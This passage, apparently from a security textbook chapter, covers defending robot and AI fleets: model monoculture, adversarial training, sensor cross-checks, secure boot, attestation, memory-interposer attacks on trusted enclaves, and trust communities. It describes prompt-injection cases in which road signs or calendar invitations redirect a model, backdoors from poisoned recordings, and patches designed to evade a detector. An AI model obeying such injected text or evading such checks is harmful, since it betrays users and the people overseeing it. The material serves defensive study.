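Suppose an attack reaches all 100,000 robots and has a 1% chance of working on any given robot. If the robots fail independently, the average loss is 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 robots. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the maker would almost certainly lose roughly 1,000 robots.

If the robots are identical and the attack works on all or none of them, the average loss is still 1,000 robots, but the maker has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100,000. The table also includes a fleet with four models that fail independently, each running on 25,000 robots.

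| Fleet | Average loss | Chance of some loss | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot independent | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Practically zero |
| Four independent models | 1,000 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One model | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

With four models, the chance that all of them resist is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so there is a 3.9% chance that at least one fails. The chance that all four fail is 0.01⁴. Diversity therefore makes some loss more likely but a total loss very unlikely, without changing the average loss. This is usually a good trade-off for a maker that could repair 25,000 robots but not 100,000, or for a city where every delivery vehicle might otherwise stop at once.

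The table also understates the risk of using a single model. An attacker who buys one robot can try 100 unrelated patterns on it in private. If each has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work, and the attacker can then use it on every robot with the same model. If the robots were independent, a pattern that worked on the attacker's robot would be no more likely than an untested one to work on another.

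The advantage of using four models depends on how well attacks transfer between them. If an attacker again has a 1% chance of building a pattern that fools one model, and a successful pattern has an 80% chance of fooling each of the other three, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 0.01 × 0.8³, or about 0.5%. This is about half the risk with a single model. With the 6.67% transfer rate from the commercial cars, the chance would be about 1 in 340,000. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured transfer differently, but it suggests that four models derived from the same original model may provide little extra protection.

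The argument against monoculture is older than these models. In *CyberInsecurity* (September 2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues applied it to Microsoft, whose software then ran on most of the world's personal computers. They warned that society had to depend less on one operating system if its critical infrastructure was "not to be disrupted in a single blow" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). They were worried about a flaw that could spread from machine to machine, but their reasoning also applies to an input that deceives every copy of a model.

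According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the report compared computing with farming, where a single crop is vulnerable for the same reason, and called on governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Geer lost his job at the security company @stake over the report, which the company said he had published without its approval. The rebuttal in *CCIA Microsoft report* disputed the core claim about the dangers of software monoculture.

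However, diversity costs money and gives defenders more code to protect, because a robot maker with four models has to train, test and repair all four. If it spreads the same security staff across them and each model's risk rises from 1% to 3%, the average loss triples to 3,000 robots and the chance of some loss rises to 11.5%. A total loss is still extremely unlikely if the models are independent, but they aren't independent if they learn from the same poisoned recordings or accept updates signed with the same stolen key.

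The choice between one model and several separate ones depends on which failure the maker most needs to avoid. If any single breach would be intolerable, one thoroughly tested model is probably safer. If the worst outcome is that everything fails on the same day, truly separate models are worth a good deal of extra expense.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training shows the model deceptive inputs while it is still learning. For each training picture, the maker's software searches for the most harmful small change and then adjusts the weights to give the right answer anyway. As a formula, with θ for the weights:

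minimise over θ the average of [max L(f(x + δ), y)], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training helps a model resist deceptive inputs but makes it less accurate on clean ones. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT tested this in a well-known 2018 paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using a model that sorted small photographs into ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. With ordinary training, the model was 95% accurate on clean pictures and 3.5% accurate under a strong attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46%, still less than half, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 87%.

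Adversarial training also covers mainly the kinds of change the maker thought to include. A model that resists faint noise may still fail on a bright patch. A sign in plain words is a different problem, since the model has read it correctly. Burbano and colleagues leave testing adversarial training against their signs to future work.

### Checking one sensor against another

An attacker who can deceive a robot's camera often can't tamper with its other sensors. Wang, Li and Xu use the sensors in the robot's joints, which measure the arm's position without the camera. From these measurements, the arm's shape and the camera's position, their software calculates where the arm should appear in the picture. It then uses the model's internal features to estimate where the model locates the arm. Some patches produce features so similar to a robot's that they create a phantom second arm, and others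 suppress the features of the real one. Both kinds of patch increase the distance between the two estimates.

The software measures the gap as follows:

D = √(Σ πₖ dₖ²)

The software divides the picture into small squares. For each square k, πₖ is the share of the robot-like features found there, and dₖ is the distance to the nearest square where the arm should be. Normally, nearly all the features are in the right place and D is close to zero. If a patch attracts 10% of them to a spot 20 squares away, D is √(0.1 × 20²), or about 6.3. When D exceeds a set threshold, the software blocks the most suspicious squares one by one until the gap closes or it reaches a limit.

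The researchers report that this check detected patches accurately and let the robot complete many more tasks under attack. They also designed attacks to evade the check, but those did less damage, because a patch that leaves the model's view of the arm intact is much weaker. But the method checks only the robot's view of its own body. A pattern that made a full kettle look empty might not change where the arm appears to be, and a misleading sign would also go undetected. The check also depends on accurate joint readings, which an intruder in the robot's software could forge.

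### Keeping text away from commands

Ignoring text from the surroundings is the simplest defence against prompt injection, but it would make a robot less useful and sometimes more dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples from edited street scenes. In one, the user tells an unprotected model to drive ahead, but it follows a billboard advertisement that says to turn right. In the other, the user says to drive forward and the model ignores a real "Road Closed" sign. The proposed defence uses a model to judge whether each sign is relevant to the task. It correctly ignored the advertisement, but an attacker can try to write a sign that looks relevant to that model.

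A second approach is to accept instructions only from people the robot can identify. Burbano and colleagues point out that this works for a smart speaker in a household but not for a car on a public street, which has to respond to road workers it has never encountered. The approach is easier for the household robots in the invented fleet, which can read a medicine label as information while taking orders only from the family.

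Nassi and colleagues recommend restricting what an assistant may do after it has read outside text. Once it has opened an invitation, for example, it shouldn't be able to operate a window unless the user confirms. It could also work out its response with and without the outside text, and check with the user when the planned actions differ. The researchers estimate that a combination of such measures would lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium. They base this on the skill, equipment and time that an attacker would then need, not on a count of attacks that the measures stopped.

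Confirmations also work only if people read them. A household that approves thirty harmless requests a day may well approve the next one without reading it, so the maker should require confirmation only for actions that could hurt someone or let a stranger in. For the most dangerous movements, a physical stop that works independently of the model is safer than another confirmation request.

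## Locking the device and the services behind it

Sensor checks and confirmation requests are software, so anyone who can replace a robot's software can remove them. To prevent this, a maker can build the robot to run only software and models the maker has approved. The protection has to start in the hardware, because a program that checks other programs could also be replaced.

### From the chip to the model

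In a typical design, the robot's main chip contains a small start-up program in read-only memory. The chip also has fuses, which the maker burns once at the factory to record the fingerprint of its public key. When the robot starts, the built-in program checks the signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if the maker signed it. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, the operating system checks the program that controls the arms, and that program checks the model. If any check fails, the robot doesn't finish starting. Engineers call this secure boot or verified boot.

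Update signatures protect a file on its way to the robot, whereas secure boot checks the stored copy at every start. If somebody opens a second-hand robot and replaces its operating system with one that streams video, the robot won't start. If an intruder alters the operating system over the network, secure boot blocks the altered version at the next restart, but the intruder can use the same flaw to get in again. The chip also needs a counter that only goes up and records the lowest version the chip may start, so that it refuses old versions with valid signatures.

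A mistake in the built-in start-up program is especially serious because the program is stored in read-only memory, which the maker can't change. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in this program on iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple couldn't fix the flaw in phones it had already sold. However, an attacker had to connect a cable, and restarting the phone removed the effect.

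Even a correct program is vulnerable to an attacker with physical access to the device. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply to make it skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. Secure boot, like any signature check, also does not protect against a poisoned model or a sign that misleads the model.

### Encrypted weights and how people copy them

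Signing a model doesn't hide its contents, so somebody who removes the robot's storage chip can still read it. The maker can prevent this by encrypting the model so that each copy works on only one robot. It encrypts the model once with a random 32-byte key, then encrypts that key separately for each robot, using a secret that stays in the robot's protected hardware. The maker therefore doesn't have to prepare 100,000 versions of a large file, and the encrypted keys for the whole fleet take up only a few megabytes.

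A thief who copies the encrypted weights from the download server, or moves a storage chip to another robot, gets nothing usable. But a robot has to decrypt the weights to use them, and every robot has the same weights, so a thief needs to extract them from only one.

The maker can decrypt and run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor built to isolate code and data from the rest of the machine. Sen and Dasgupta point out that this slows the device down, that some of these environments leak information through side channels such as timing, and that many of the smallest chips don't fully support them. Large models usually run on a separate graphics or AI chip, which needs its own protection. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a report for Google, lists side channels and malware among the known threats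 to such chips.

Phones provide some evidence of how often protection fails. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used models on the phone. Of these, 41% didn't protect their models at all. The researchers tested some of the protected apps and extracted models from 66% of them with fairly simple methods, mainly by running the app and copying the decrypted model from memory. If that rate held for all the protected apps, a thief could have copied models from about 80% of the 1,468. The study is five years old and provides little evidence about keys in protected hardware, but it shows that encrypting the file alone is weak protection.

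Other attackers measure the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off. In 2024, Ashley Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University did this with a probe near Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs models on small devices, and recovered the settings of a model's layers with 99.91% accuracy. They didn't recover the weights, so a copycat would still have to train the model. Even so, a robot maker should probably expect somebody to extract its weights eventually, and avoid any safety measure that depends on keeping them secret.

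### How a server checks a robot

The maker's server can't tell from a robot's ordinary messages whether secure boot worked. Remote attestation gives it a way to check:

1. The server sends the robot a fresh random number.
2. The robot retrieves a record of its software, called a measurement, which its hardware built up during start-up. Each program took the fingerprint of the next one before running it.
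3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number together, with a key that the robot's ordinary software can't read.
4. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI in the cloud, calls an approved value a "golden measurement".

The hardware updates the record like this:

M(new) = H(M(old), H(program))

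H is the function that computes fingerprints. Software can add to the record but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase its own entry, which was made before the program started.

Suppose the owner of robot 40,217 gets past secure boot and changes the operating system so that the robot uploads forged recordings. The server sends the robot a random number, 5831, and the robot's hardware signs its measurement, 9C04, together with that number. The server refuses the recordings because the approved measurement is 71BE. If the owner changes 9C04 to 71BE in the report, the signature no longer matches. If he sends a report from before the change, it contains an old random number instead of 5831.

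He could also forward 5831 to an unmodified robot and pass off its report as his own. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a proxy or relay attack. To block it, the hardware can create a key pair for the connection and include the public key in the signed report. The server then encrypts the connection with that key, so only the unmodified robot can read it.

Now suppose robot 52,006 runs release 41 exactly as the maker sent it, but the release has a flaw in its Bluetooth setup. A hijacked robot nearby exploits the flaw and takes control of a program in memory. The server sends 2207, and the hardware signs that number together with 71BE, the measurement it made at start-up. The report is accurate, so the server accepts the robot even though an attacker now controls the robot.

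Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can remove release 41 from the approved list. But if 30,000 robots haven't installed release 42 yet, the server would refuse their connections, even though their owners did nothing wrong. The maker could let those robots connect only to download the update, which would at least keep them away from the training data and other people's devices.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

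Attestation also lets a device check a server. A phone that can't run a large model has to send the user's request to a server that can, and the server has to decrypt the request to answer it. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024, to keep even its own staff from reading these requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five guarantees for the system.

| Guarantee | Main measures |
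|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server deletes the request after answering and changes its disk encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Secure boot and signed code allow only software that Apple approved for that server |
| No privileged runtime access | The server has no remote shell, and only specified logs can leave it |
| Non-targetability | An outside company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and each request is readable by only a few servers |
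| Verifiable transparency | Apple publishes the software and records its measurements in a public log |

Before sending a request, the phone obtains the certificates and measurements of several servers. It compares the measurements with the public log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that match can read it. Apple can add to the log but can't remove an entry without detection. If Apple ran a version of the server software that secretly saved requests, it would have to list that version in the log, or phones wouldn't send requests to the servers running it. Apple promised to publish each version's software within 90 days of listing it, so outsiders might have to wait that long to examine a new version.

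Apple also considered attackers who break into a server physically. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server arrives. If an attacker still gets control of one, the relay and the way phones choose servers limit the harm. If each phone encrypted its request for 10 servers picked at random from 1,000, the attacker could read about 1% of all requests but couldn't choose whose. Someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of having at least one read, though that request wouldn't include a name or internet address.

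Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by an American security firm, objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple makes the servers, certifies them and writes the phone software that checks them. Outside audits reduce this problem a little. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examines Apple's controls over server setup for the year to April 2026.

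Approved software can still be vulnerable. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that Drinor, a researcher at the security company, found in Private Cloud Compute. The flaw was in darwin-init, a program that downloads and unpacks other software while the server starts. Darwin-init added the file names in an archive to a folder's path without checking them. Each ".." in a name moves up one folder, so a name with enough of them could make darwin-init write a file anywhere on the server.

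The function that should have checked the settings for these downloads was empty in Apple's published source code. The fingerprint for each download was also optional, so an attacker who supplied the settings could leave it out. In Apple's virtual test environment for researchers, Drinor wrote files with full administrator rights and redirected the server's operating data to his own machine. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, Apple says an attacker "in a privileged network position" might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000. Comparing measurements with the log couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the faulty program was part of Apple's own software.

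### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar service for its Gemini models in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), trusted execution environments on AMD processors handle requests, and hardened versions of Google's own AI chips run the models. The phone checks the first server it contacts, and that server and the ones behind it check one another. Like Apple, Google uses outside relays to hide users' internet addresses and gives administrators no access to their data.

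At launch, outsiders could verify less of Google's service than of Apple's. Google published the fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger, while Apple published the programs themselves. Outsiders can use a fingerprint to detect that a program has changed, but not to learn what it does. The phone also relied on a key that Google gave to servers after an internal check. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence for that check, but only in a later release.

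Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design and parts of the code. According to The Hacker News (2025), the firm found that timing differences in the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would make the timing hard to interpret. NCC Group (2025) noted that its review covered a few components only in part, including attestation between servers.

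### Reading a server's memory for under $1,000

Many cloud services use trusted execution environments from Intel (SGX and TDX) or AMD (SEV-SNP). These encrypt data in memory so that cloud administrators can't read it. In 2025, several research teams broke them with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

The attacks work because these processors produce the same encrypted version each time a program writes the same data to the same address. An attacker who watches the memory can't decrypt it directly but can recognise repeats and gradually work out what they mean.

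Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the board behaved normally during start-up and passed every check. After the researchers flipped a switch, it redirected protected addresses to memory they controlled, so they could corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The attack worked on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, a separate attack on SGX, also needed DDR4.

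TEE.fail, published on 28 October 2025, extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They also had to modify the operating system's kernel, which is easy for somebody who owns the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes.

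The team's main target was the key that certifies Intel's attestation reports. A signature of this type contains two public numbers, r and s. Leaving out the remainder arithmetic that real signatures use, the signer computes

s = (h + r × d) / k

where h is the fingerprint of the message, d is the private key and k is a secret number that the signer uses only once. To use k, the processor breaks it into small pieces and looks up a value in a table for each piece. The researchers recognised the encrypted values in memory, which gave them k. They could then rearrange the equation to find the private key:

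d = (s × k − h) / r

For example, if a signature has h = 12, r = 4 and s = 8, an attacker who learns that k is 5 can calculate from that signature alone that d is (8 × 5 − 12) / 4, or 7.

The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With it, the researchers could sign reports falsely certifying any software as running under Intel's protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own, and ran AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's check. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted data from the host's software.

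Both chip makers replied that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks like this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) puts them out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel's older consumer chips resisted this kind of attack by changing the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while server chips can protect up to a terabyte.

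The chip makers' position makes some sense in a data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that a customer trusts the cloud company not to tamper physically with running machines, but doesn't have to trust the people who administer its software. This position makes less sense for blockchain services that accept any computer with a valid attestation report, wherever it is, or for a fleet of robots in strangers' homes.

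The researchers attacked server processors, so their results don't transfer directly to robots or phones. Many smaller devices use Arm's TrustZone, which separates protected memory from the rest but doesn't itself encrypt it. An attacker who can physically reach that memory may be able to read it without the researchers' methods. Phone makers often stack the memory on top of the processor, which makes it harder to reach.

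### Checking who has the machine

In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel's TDX, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the Nvidia chips release their encryption keys only after attestation succeeds, and that the weights stay protected as they move between processors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple is also keeping its own servers running.

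Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions that matter after TEE.fail. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't be enough to forge a report. Neither precaution would stop somebody inside a Google data centre from attaching an interposer to a genuine server. Apple depends largely on Google's physical security to prevent that. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

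Google's control of the buildings also raises a legal question. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand that Google had to obey but Apple would have fought.

Sakurai proposes a way for other organisations to show that they control a machine. The organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it keeps in a guarded building. A user's software compares that number with the one in the attestation report. An attacker who steals a key from a machine at home still fails, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the home machine's number. In tests on Intel systems, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The method assumes that the organisation's staff don't attack the machines. It also wouldn't help much with household robots, since the certificate could only confirm that a robot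 had gone to a customer, who has the physical access these attacks require.

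## Trusted communities: deciding which devices and people may take part

A maker that knows which customer has a robot still doesn't know what the customer will do with it. The customer might upload forged recordings, or sell the robot to somebody who will. The maker of the 100,000 robots therefore needs rules about which robots, repairers and data suppliers may take part.

Any trusted community needs a way to admit members, rules for their conduct and a way to expel them. To admit a repairer, for example, a robot maker might check her business and issue her a certificate. The rules might let her read a robot's fault log during a booked repair but never access its camera. Somebody has to check that members follow the rules, or the maker won't know whom to expel. To expel the repairer, the maker tells its servers and robots to refuse her certificate, but this achieves little if she can register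 again under a new name.

Communities differ most in their grounds for admitting a member. The table compares three approaches.

| Basis | Admission | Conduct | Expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Other members have had good experiences with the newcomer | Members rate one another, and a manager watches some of them | The manager removes the member |
| Certified identity | A maker or authority issues a certificate | Devices limit what others may do, or report suspicious messages | The authority revokes the certificate |
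| Vetted access | A provider examines each applicant | The provider monitors use | The provider closes the account |

### Computers that rate one another

Between 2010 and 2016, researchers in Hannover and Augsburg developed a form of earned trust for desktop grids, in which people lend one another spare computing time. *Trust communities* (Edenhofer, Tomforde and colleagues, 2016) uses film rendering as an example. One frame of Pixar's *Cars 2* took 11.5 hours to compute, and different computers can work on different frames at the same time.

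On each computer, a program called an agent hands out its owner's work and decides whose work to accept. Anyone can join, so some agents will be free riders, which submit work but refuse everyone else's. Others, called egoists, accept work and often return fake results.

After each interaction, an agent rates the other from −1, for example if it refused the work, to 1 if it returned a correct result on time. "Trust" here is a number calculated from such experiences. Steghöfer, Nafz and colleagues (2010), in *Formal specification and analysis of trusted communities*, use a simple version:

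f = α × g − (1 − α) × b

Here g and b are the numbers of good and bad experiences that other agents have had with a particular agent, and α sets how much each kind counts. If α is 0.2, one bad experience cancels four good ones. An agent with ten good experiences and two bad ones scores 0.4, and one more bad experience lowers its score to −0.4, after which the other agents refuse its work.

A busy computer may have good reason to turn work away, so the agent that asked has to judge whether a refusal was justified before it records a bad experience. Steghöfer and colleagues argue that a free rider's score can only fall, so other agents will stop choosing it as long as they have better partners. When good partners are scarce, they may still ask the free rider, which gives it a chance to cooperate and recover its score.

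In this way, reliable agents end up dealing mostly with one another, although nobody keeps a list of members. The researchers later added a formal group. When enough agents trust one another strongly and expect to benefit, they negotiate over who should join and elect a manager from among themselves. Members must accept work from other members and tell them how long their queues are. In return, they can stop sending the same piece of work to several computers as a precaution. Edenhofer and colleagues put the overhead of BOINC, a widely used volunteer computing system, at 50% or more because it duplicates every piece of work.

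The other members do the manager's own work in exchange for the time it spends managing. In *Trusted Community*, Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues describe how such a group could break up. Members leave if they gain nothing from belonging, and each departure leaves the rest with fewer partners and more management tasks, so more of them may leave. The manager can try to prevent this by giving fewer tasks to a member that is about to leave.

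### Expelling a trusted member

Ratings are slow to expose an agent that behaves well for a long time and then turns hostile. With α at 0.2, an agent with 400 good experiences could fail other agents 100 times before its score fell to zero. Klejnowski, Niemann and colleagues (2014), in *Using Trusted Communities to Improve the Speedup of Agents*, call this problem over-confidence. They solve it with a contract that requires each member to complete the work it accepts from other members. If a member breaks the contract, the manager can expel it at once, however high its score.

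The manager still has to detect the breach, and it can't monitor every member. Edenhofer and colleagues simulated a community in which the manager monitored between 5% and 25% of members at a time and expelled a member after the third incident it detected. It cleared a member's earlier incidents after 10,000 time steps without a new one. When the manager monitored only a small share of members, it found misbehaving ones sooner by choosing those with accusations against them or poor reputations than by choosing at random.

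Random checks can take a long time to expose a member who misbehaves. If the manager has a 5% chance of seeing any one incident, a member will commit 60 on average by the time the manager has seen three, even without the forgiveness rule. At 25%, the average is 12. But if the manager chooses whom to watch based on accusations, a hostile group can draw its attention to honest members by accusing them.

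### What the simulations measured

The researchers measured speedup, which is the time a computer would need to do a job alone divided by the time the job takes with help. A job that takes 60 hours alone and 10 hours on the grid has a speedup of 6. Edenhofer and colleagues compared loose groups and managed communities with clans, an older design in which any member can invite others and nobody is in charge.

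The basic simulation had 250 agents, of which 80% cooperated, 10% were free riders and 10% were egoists. One variation added cunning agents, which cooperated until their reputation reached 0.5 and then took advantage of others until it dropped below 0.1. Another included defectors, which had a 20% chance of returning a wrong result.

| Agents in the simulation | Loose groups | Clans | Managed communities |
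|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture | 5.41 | 7.22 | 8.49 |
| With 30% cunning agents | 4.69 | 6.39 | 7.35 |
| With 30% defectors | 5.32 | 6.94 | 6.70 |

Managed communities were fastest in the first two cases, but clans were slightly faster when 30% of agents were defectors. Compared with the basic mixture, the speedup fell by 21% in managed communities and by 4% in clans. One likely reason is that members of a managed community no longer duplicate work, and duplicates can expose wrong results. Of the results that agents accepted in managed communities, 0.9% were wrong. A film studio could probably repair that many frames, but a similar share of poisoned recordings might be enough to plant a backdoor in a robot's model.

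The researchers also simulated a mass attack in which 250 hostile agents joined at once, doubling the population. The speedup fell by about 13% in managed communities, 69% in clans and 80% in loose groups. Managed communities recovered in about 20,000 time steps, and loose groups took more than twice as long. The attackers arrived as strangers, and members could keep working with one another. The test therefore shows that a closed group can withstand a mass attack by outsiders, but it is weak evidence about an attack by the group's own members.

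### Attacks that the researchers described

Kantert, Klejnowski and colleagues list about 40 threats to such a grid in *A Threatmodel for Trust-based Systems Consisting of Open, Heterogeneous and Distributed Agents*. A member can exploit the others because they have dropped their usual precautions. Agents can give one another undeserved praise or ruin a rival's reputation with false complaints. The manager can expel honest members, issue harmful rules or dissolve the whole group.

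Some attacks bypass the ratings. An intruder could alter the database of reputations, impersonate a respected member or rig the election of the manager. The researchers conclude that a trust system can't work without ordinary security, so the maker of the robot fleet can't use ratings instead of signatures and permission checks.

A large group of free riders can also cause a trust breakdown, in which honest agents stop cooperating with one another. The free riders ask everyone for help and refuse to give any. Honest agents respond by refusing the free riders' work, but these refusals lower their own ratings too. As their ratings fall, honest agents begin to refuse one another's work, and eventually no agent trusts any other. A managed community resists this because its members can ignore outside ratings and keep cooperating.

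Free riders who work together are harder to detect. In *Detecting Colluding Attackers in Distributed Grid Systems*, Kantert, Kauder and colleagues simulated ten free riders among 90 honest agents. The ten pretended to work for one another and exchanged good ratings so that honest agents would accept their real work. To find them, the researchers mapped who trusted whom and used an algorithm to look for tightly connected clusters.

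The best version detected the ten attackers well, scoring about 0.94 on the researchers' measure of how cleanly it separated the groups. The same algorithm's score stayed below 0.3 when it took the direction of each rating into account. The method needs a central observer to collect everyone's ratings. It identifies the attackers but does not isolate them, which the researchers left to future work.

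*Advanced Attacks to Trusted Communities in Multi-agent Systems* (Edenhofer, Kantert and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system it tested quickly recognised even advanced attacks, but these were attacks the designers had thought of. *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems* (Gunes, Tran-Thanh and Norman) observes that researchers usually test such systems only against known attacks, and proposes a way to search for new ones automatically. Real attackers can study the rules and then invent a strategy, so good results in a simulation are weaker evidence than they may seem.

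### Certificates for household devices

The Matter standard for smart homes relies on certificates rather than reputation, which can take months to build, because owners need to use a new lamp right away. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group that includes Apple, Google and Amazon, published the first version in 2022.

Each Matter device leaves the factory with its own secret key and a certificate that identifies its maker and model. To add a lamp, the owner scans a code on it with a phone, which uses the code to open an encrypted connection. The phone sends the lamp a random number, and the lamp signs it with its secret key. The phone then checks that the lamp's certificate leads back to an authority in the Alliance's public ledger and that the Alliance has certified this model. If the checks succeed, the home's control system gives the lamp a second certificate, which it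 uses to identify itself to other devices in the home.

The factory-certificate check, known in Matter as device attestation, mainly establishes the device's make and model. Unlike server attestation, it doesn't give the phone a reliable record of all the software the lamp is running. A certified lamp can still have security flaws. If somebody extracts the key from one genuine lamp, a home-made gadget can use it to pass as that lamp.

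Matter controls device behaviour mainly by limiting permissions. Each device keeps a list of what may control it, so a hijacked lamp can't unlock the front door unless the lock's list allows it to. Matter has no general system for devices to rate one another or report suspicious behaviour.

An owner can remove a device from the home's system. Phones can also use the Alliance's ledger to find lists of revoked factory certificates, but a phone normally checks the factory certificate only when the owner adds the device. If the maker discovers a stolen key a year later, revoking the matching certificate may keep fake lamps out of new homes without removing those already in use.

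### Certificates for cars

Some cars broadcast their position, speed and direction up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can avoid a collision. Two cars may meet only once, for a few seconds, so they can't establish trust through repeated contact. Each car therefore signs its messages, and the receiving car checks that the signature comes with a valid certificate.

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow it around a city. The American design, the Security Credential Management System, avoids this by giving each car many short-lived certificates that don't name the car or its owner. Typically, 20 are valid in any one week, and the car switches between them. But this makes it harder to expel a car, because the authority has to cancel certificates that don't appear to belong together.

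Suppose a car in a traffic jam receives a message from another car giving its speed in the same jam as 200 km/h. The receiving car can ignore the message and send a copy, with the sender's certificate, to an organisation called the misbehaviour authority. The authority compares reports from several cars, since any one reporting car may be faulty or its owner malicious. If it concludes that the sender is misbehaving, it asks the organisations that issued the sending car's certificates to help identify the others. No organisation has enough information to do this alone, which protects drivers' privacy from a curious employee.

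The authority then stops the car from getting new certificates and adds it to a revocation list. The list contains secret numbers from which other cars can calculate labels for the misbehaving car's current and future certificates, so it doesn't have to include every certificate separately. The other cars reject any message with one of those labels. The calculation only works forwards in time, so the list doesn't reveal where the car had been.

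Shutting out a misbehaving car takes time. If a car starts sending false warnings on Monday and the authority revokes its certificates on Wednesday, another car that doesn't receive the revocation list until Friday could accept the warnings for four days. Under the European design, the authority stops issuing new short-lived certificates to the misbehaving car instead of sending other cars a list of revoked ones. The car can therefore continue until its existing certificates expire, which may take up to three months.

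Even a genuine car will sign false positions with valid certificates if its position sensor is broken or an attacker has altered its software. Receiving cars still need to compare messages with what their own cameras and radar detect.

### Selected defenders

AI developers face a similar decision about who may use their strongest models. A model that finds flaws in software can help a device maker repair its update server or help an attacker break into it. A developer that keeps the model's weights on its own servers can limit the full capability to people it has vetted.

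In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies and to other organisations that build or maintain critical software, rather than releasing the model to the public. OpenAI had already started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. It asks individual users to verify their identity and lets companies apply on behalf of their security teams. It still prohibits uses such as stealing data or testing systems without permission.

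A passport check can admit many people, but it confirms only who they are, not what they intend to do. Choosing organisations that maintain critical software directs help to places where one repair can protect many users, but the developer must judge which software is critical.

Those left out have good reason to complain. A robot maker with 20 employees may need help more than a large software company, but is less likely to be on a developer's list. Independent researchers often find flaws in products whose makers never asked them to look, as Azdoufal did, and their work can resemble an attack. An organisation outside the developer's country may also find it harder to prove its identity or get a reply. Meanwhile, an attacker who already has another capable model doesn't have to wait for approval.

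Selective access is easier to defend for a short period, while the chosen organisations repair the flaws they find. The longer it lasts, the more it favours companies that were already large. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria, answering applications by a deadline and letting rejected applicants appeal.

Expelling a member is simpler here than with cars or lamps, because the provider can close the account and stop all further use. It can also monitor requests for signs of an attack. But an expelled member still knows about any flaws they have already found.

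### One attacker with 45 identities

Communities that count votes, ratings or reports need to know that each identity belongs to a different participant. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. In a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*, the computer scientist John Douceur argued that without a central authority to check identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources.

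Kantert, Klejnowski and colleagues use the term for a slightly different but also serious problem, in which an agent abandons a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. In the simulations by Edenhofer and colleagues, newcomers started with a reputation of 0.05, so an agent with −0.6 would immediately improve its score by registering again. A lower starting score would discourage this but also make it harder for honest newcomers to join.

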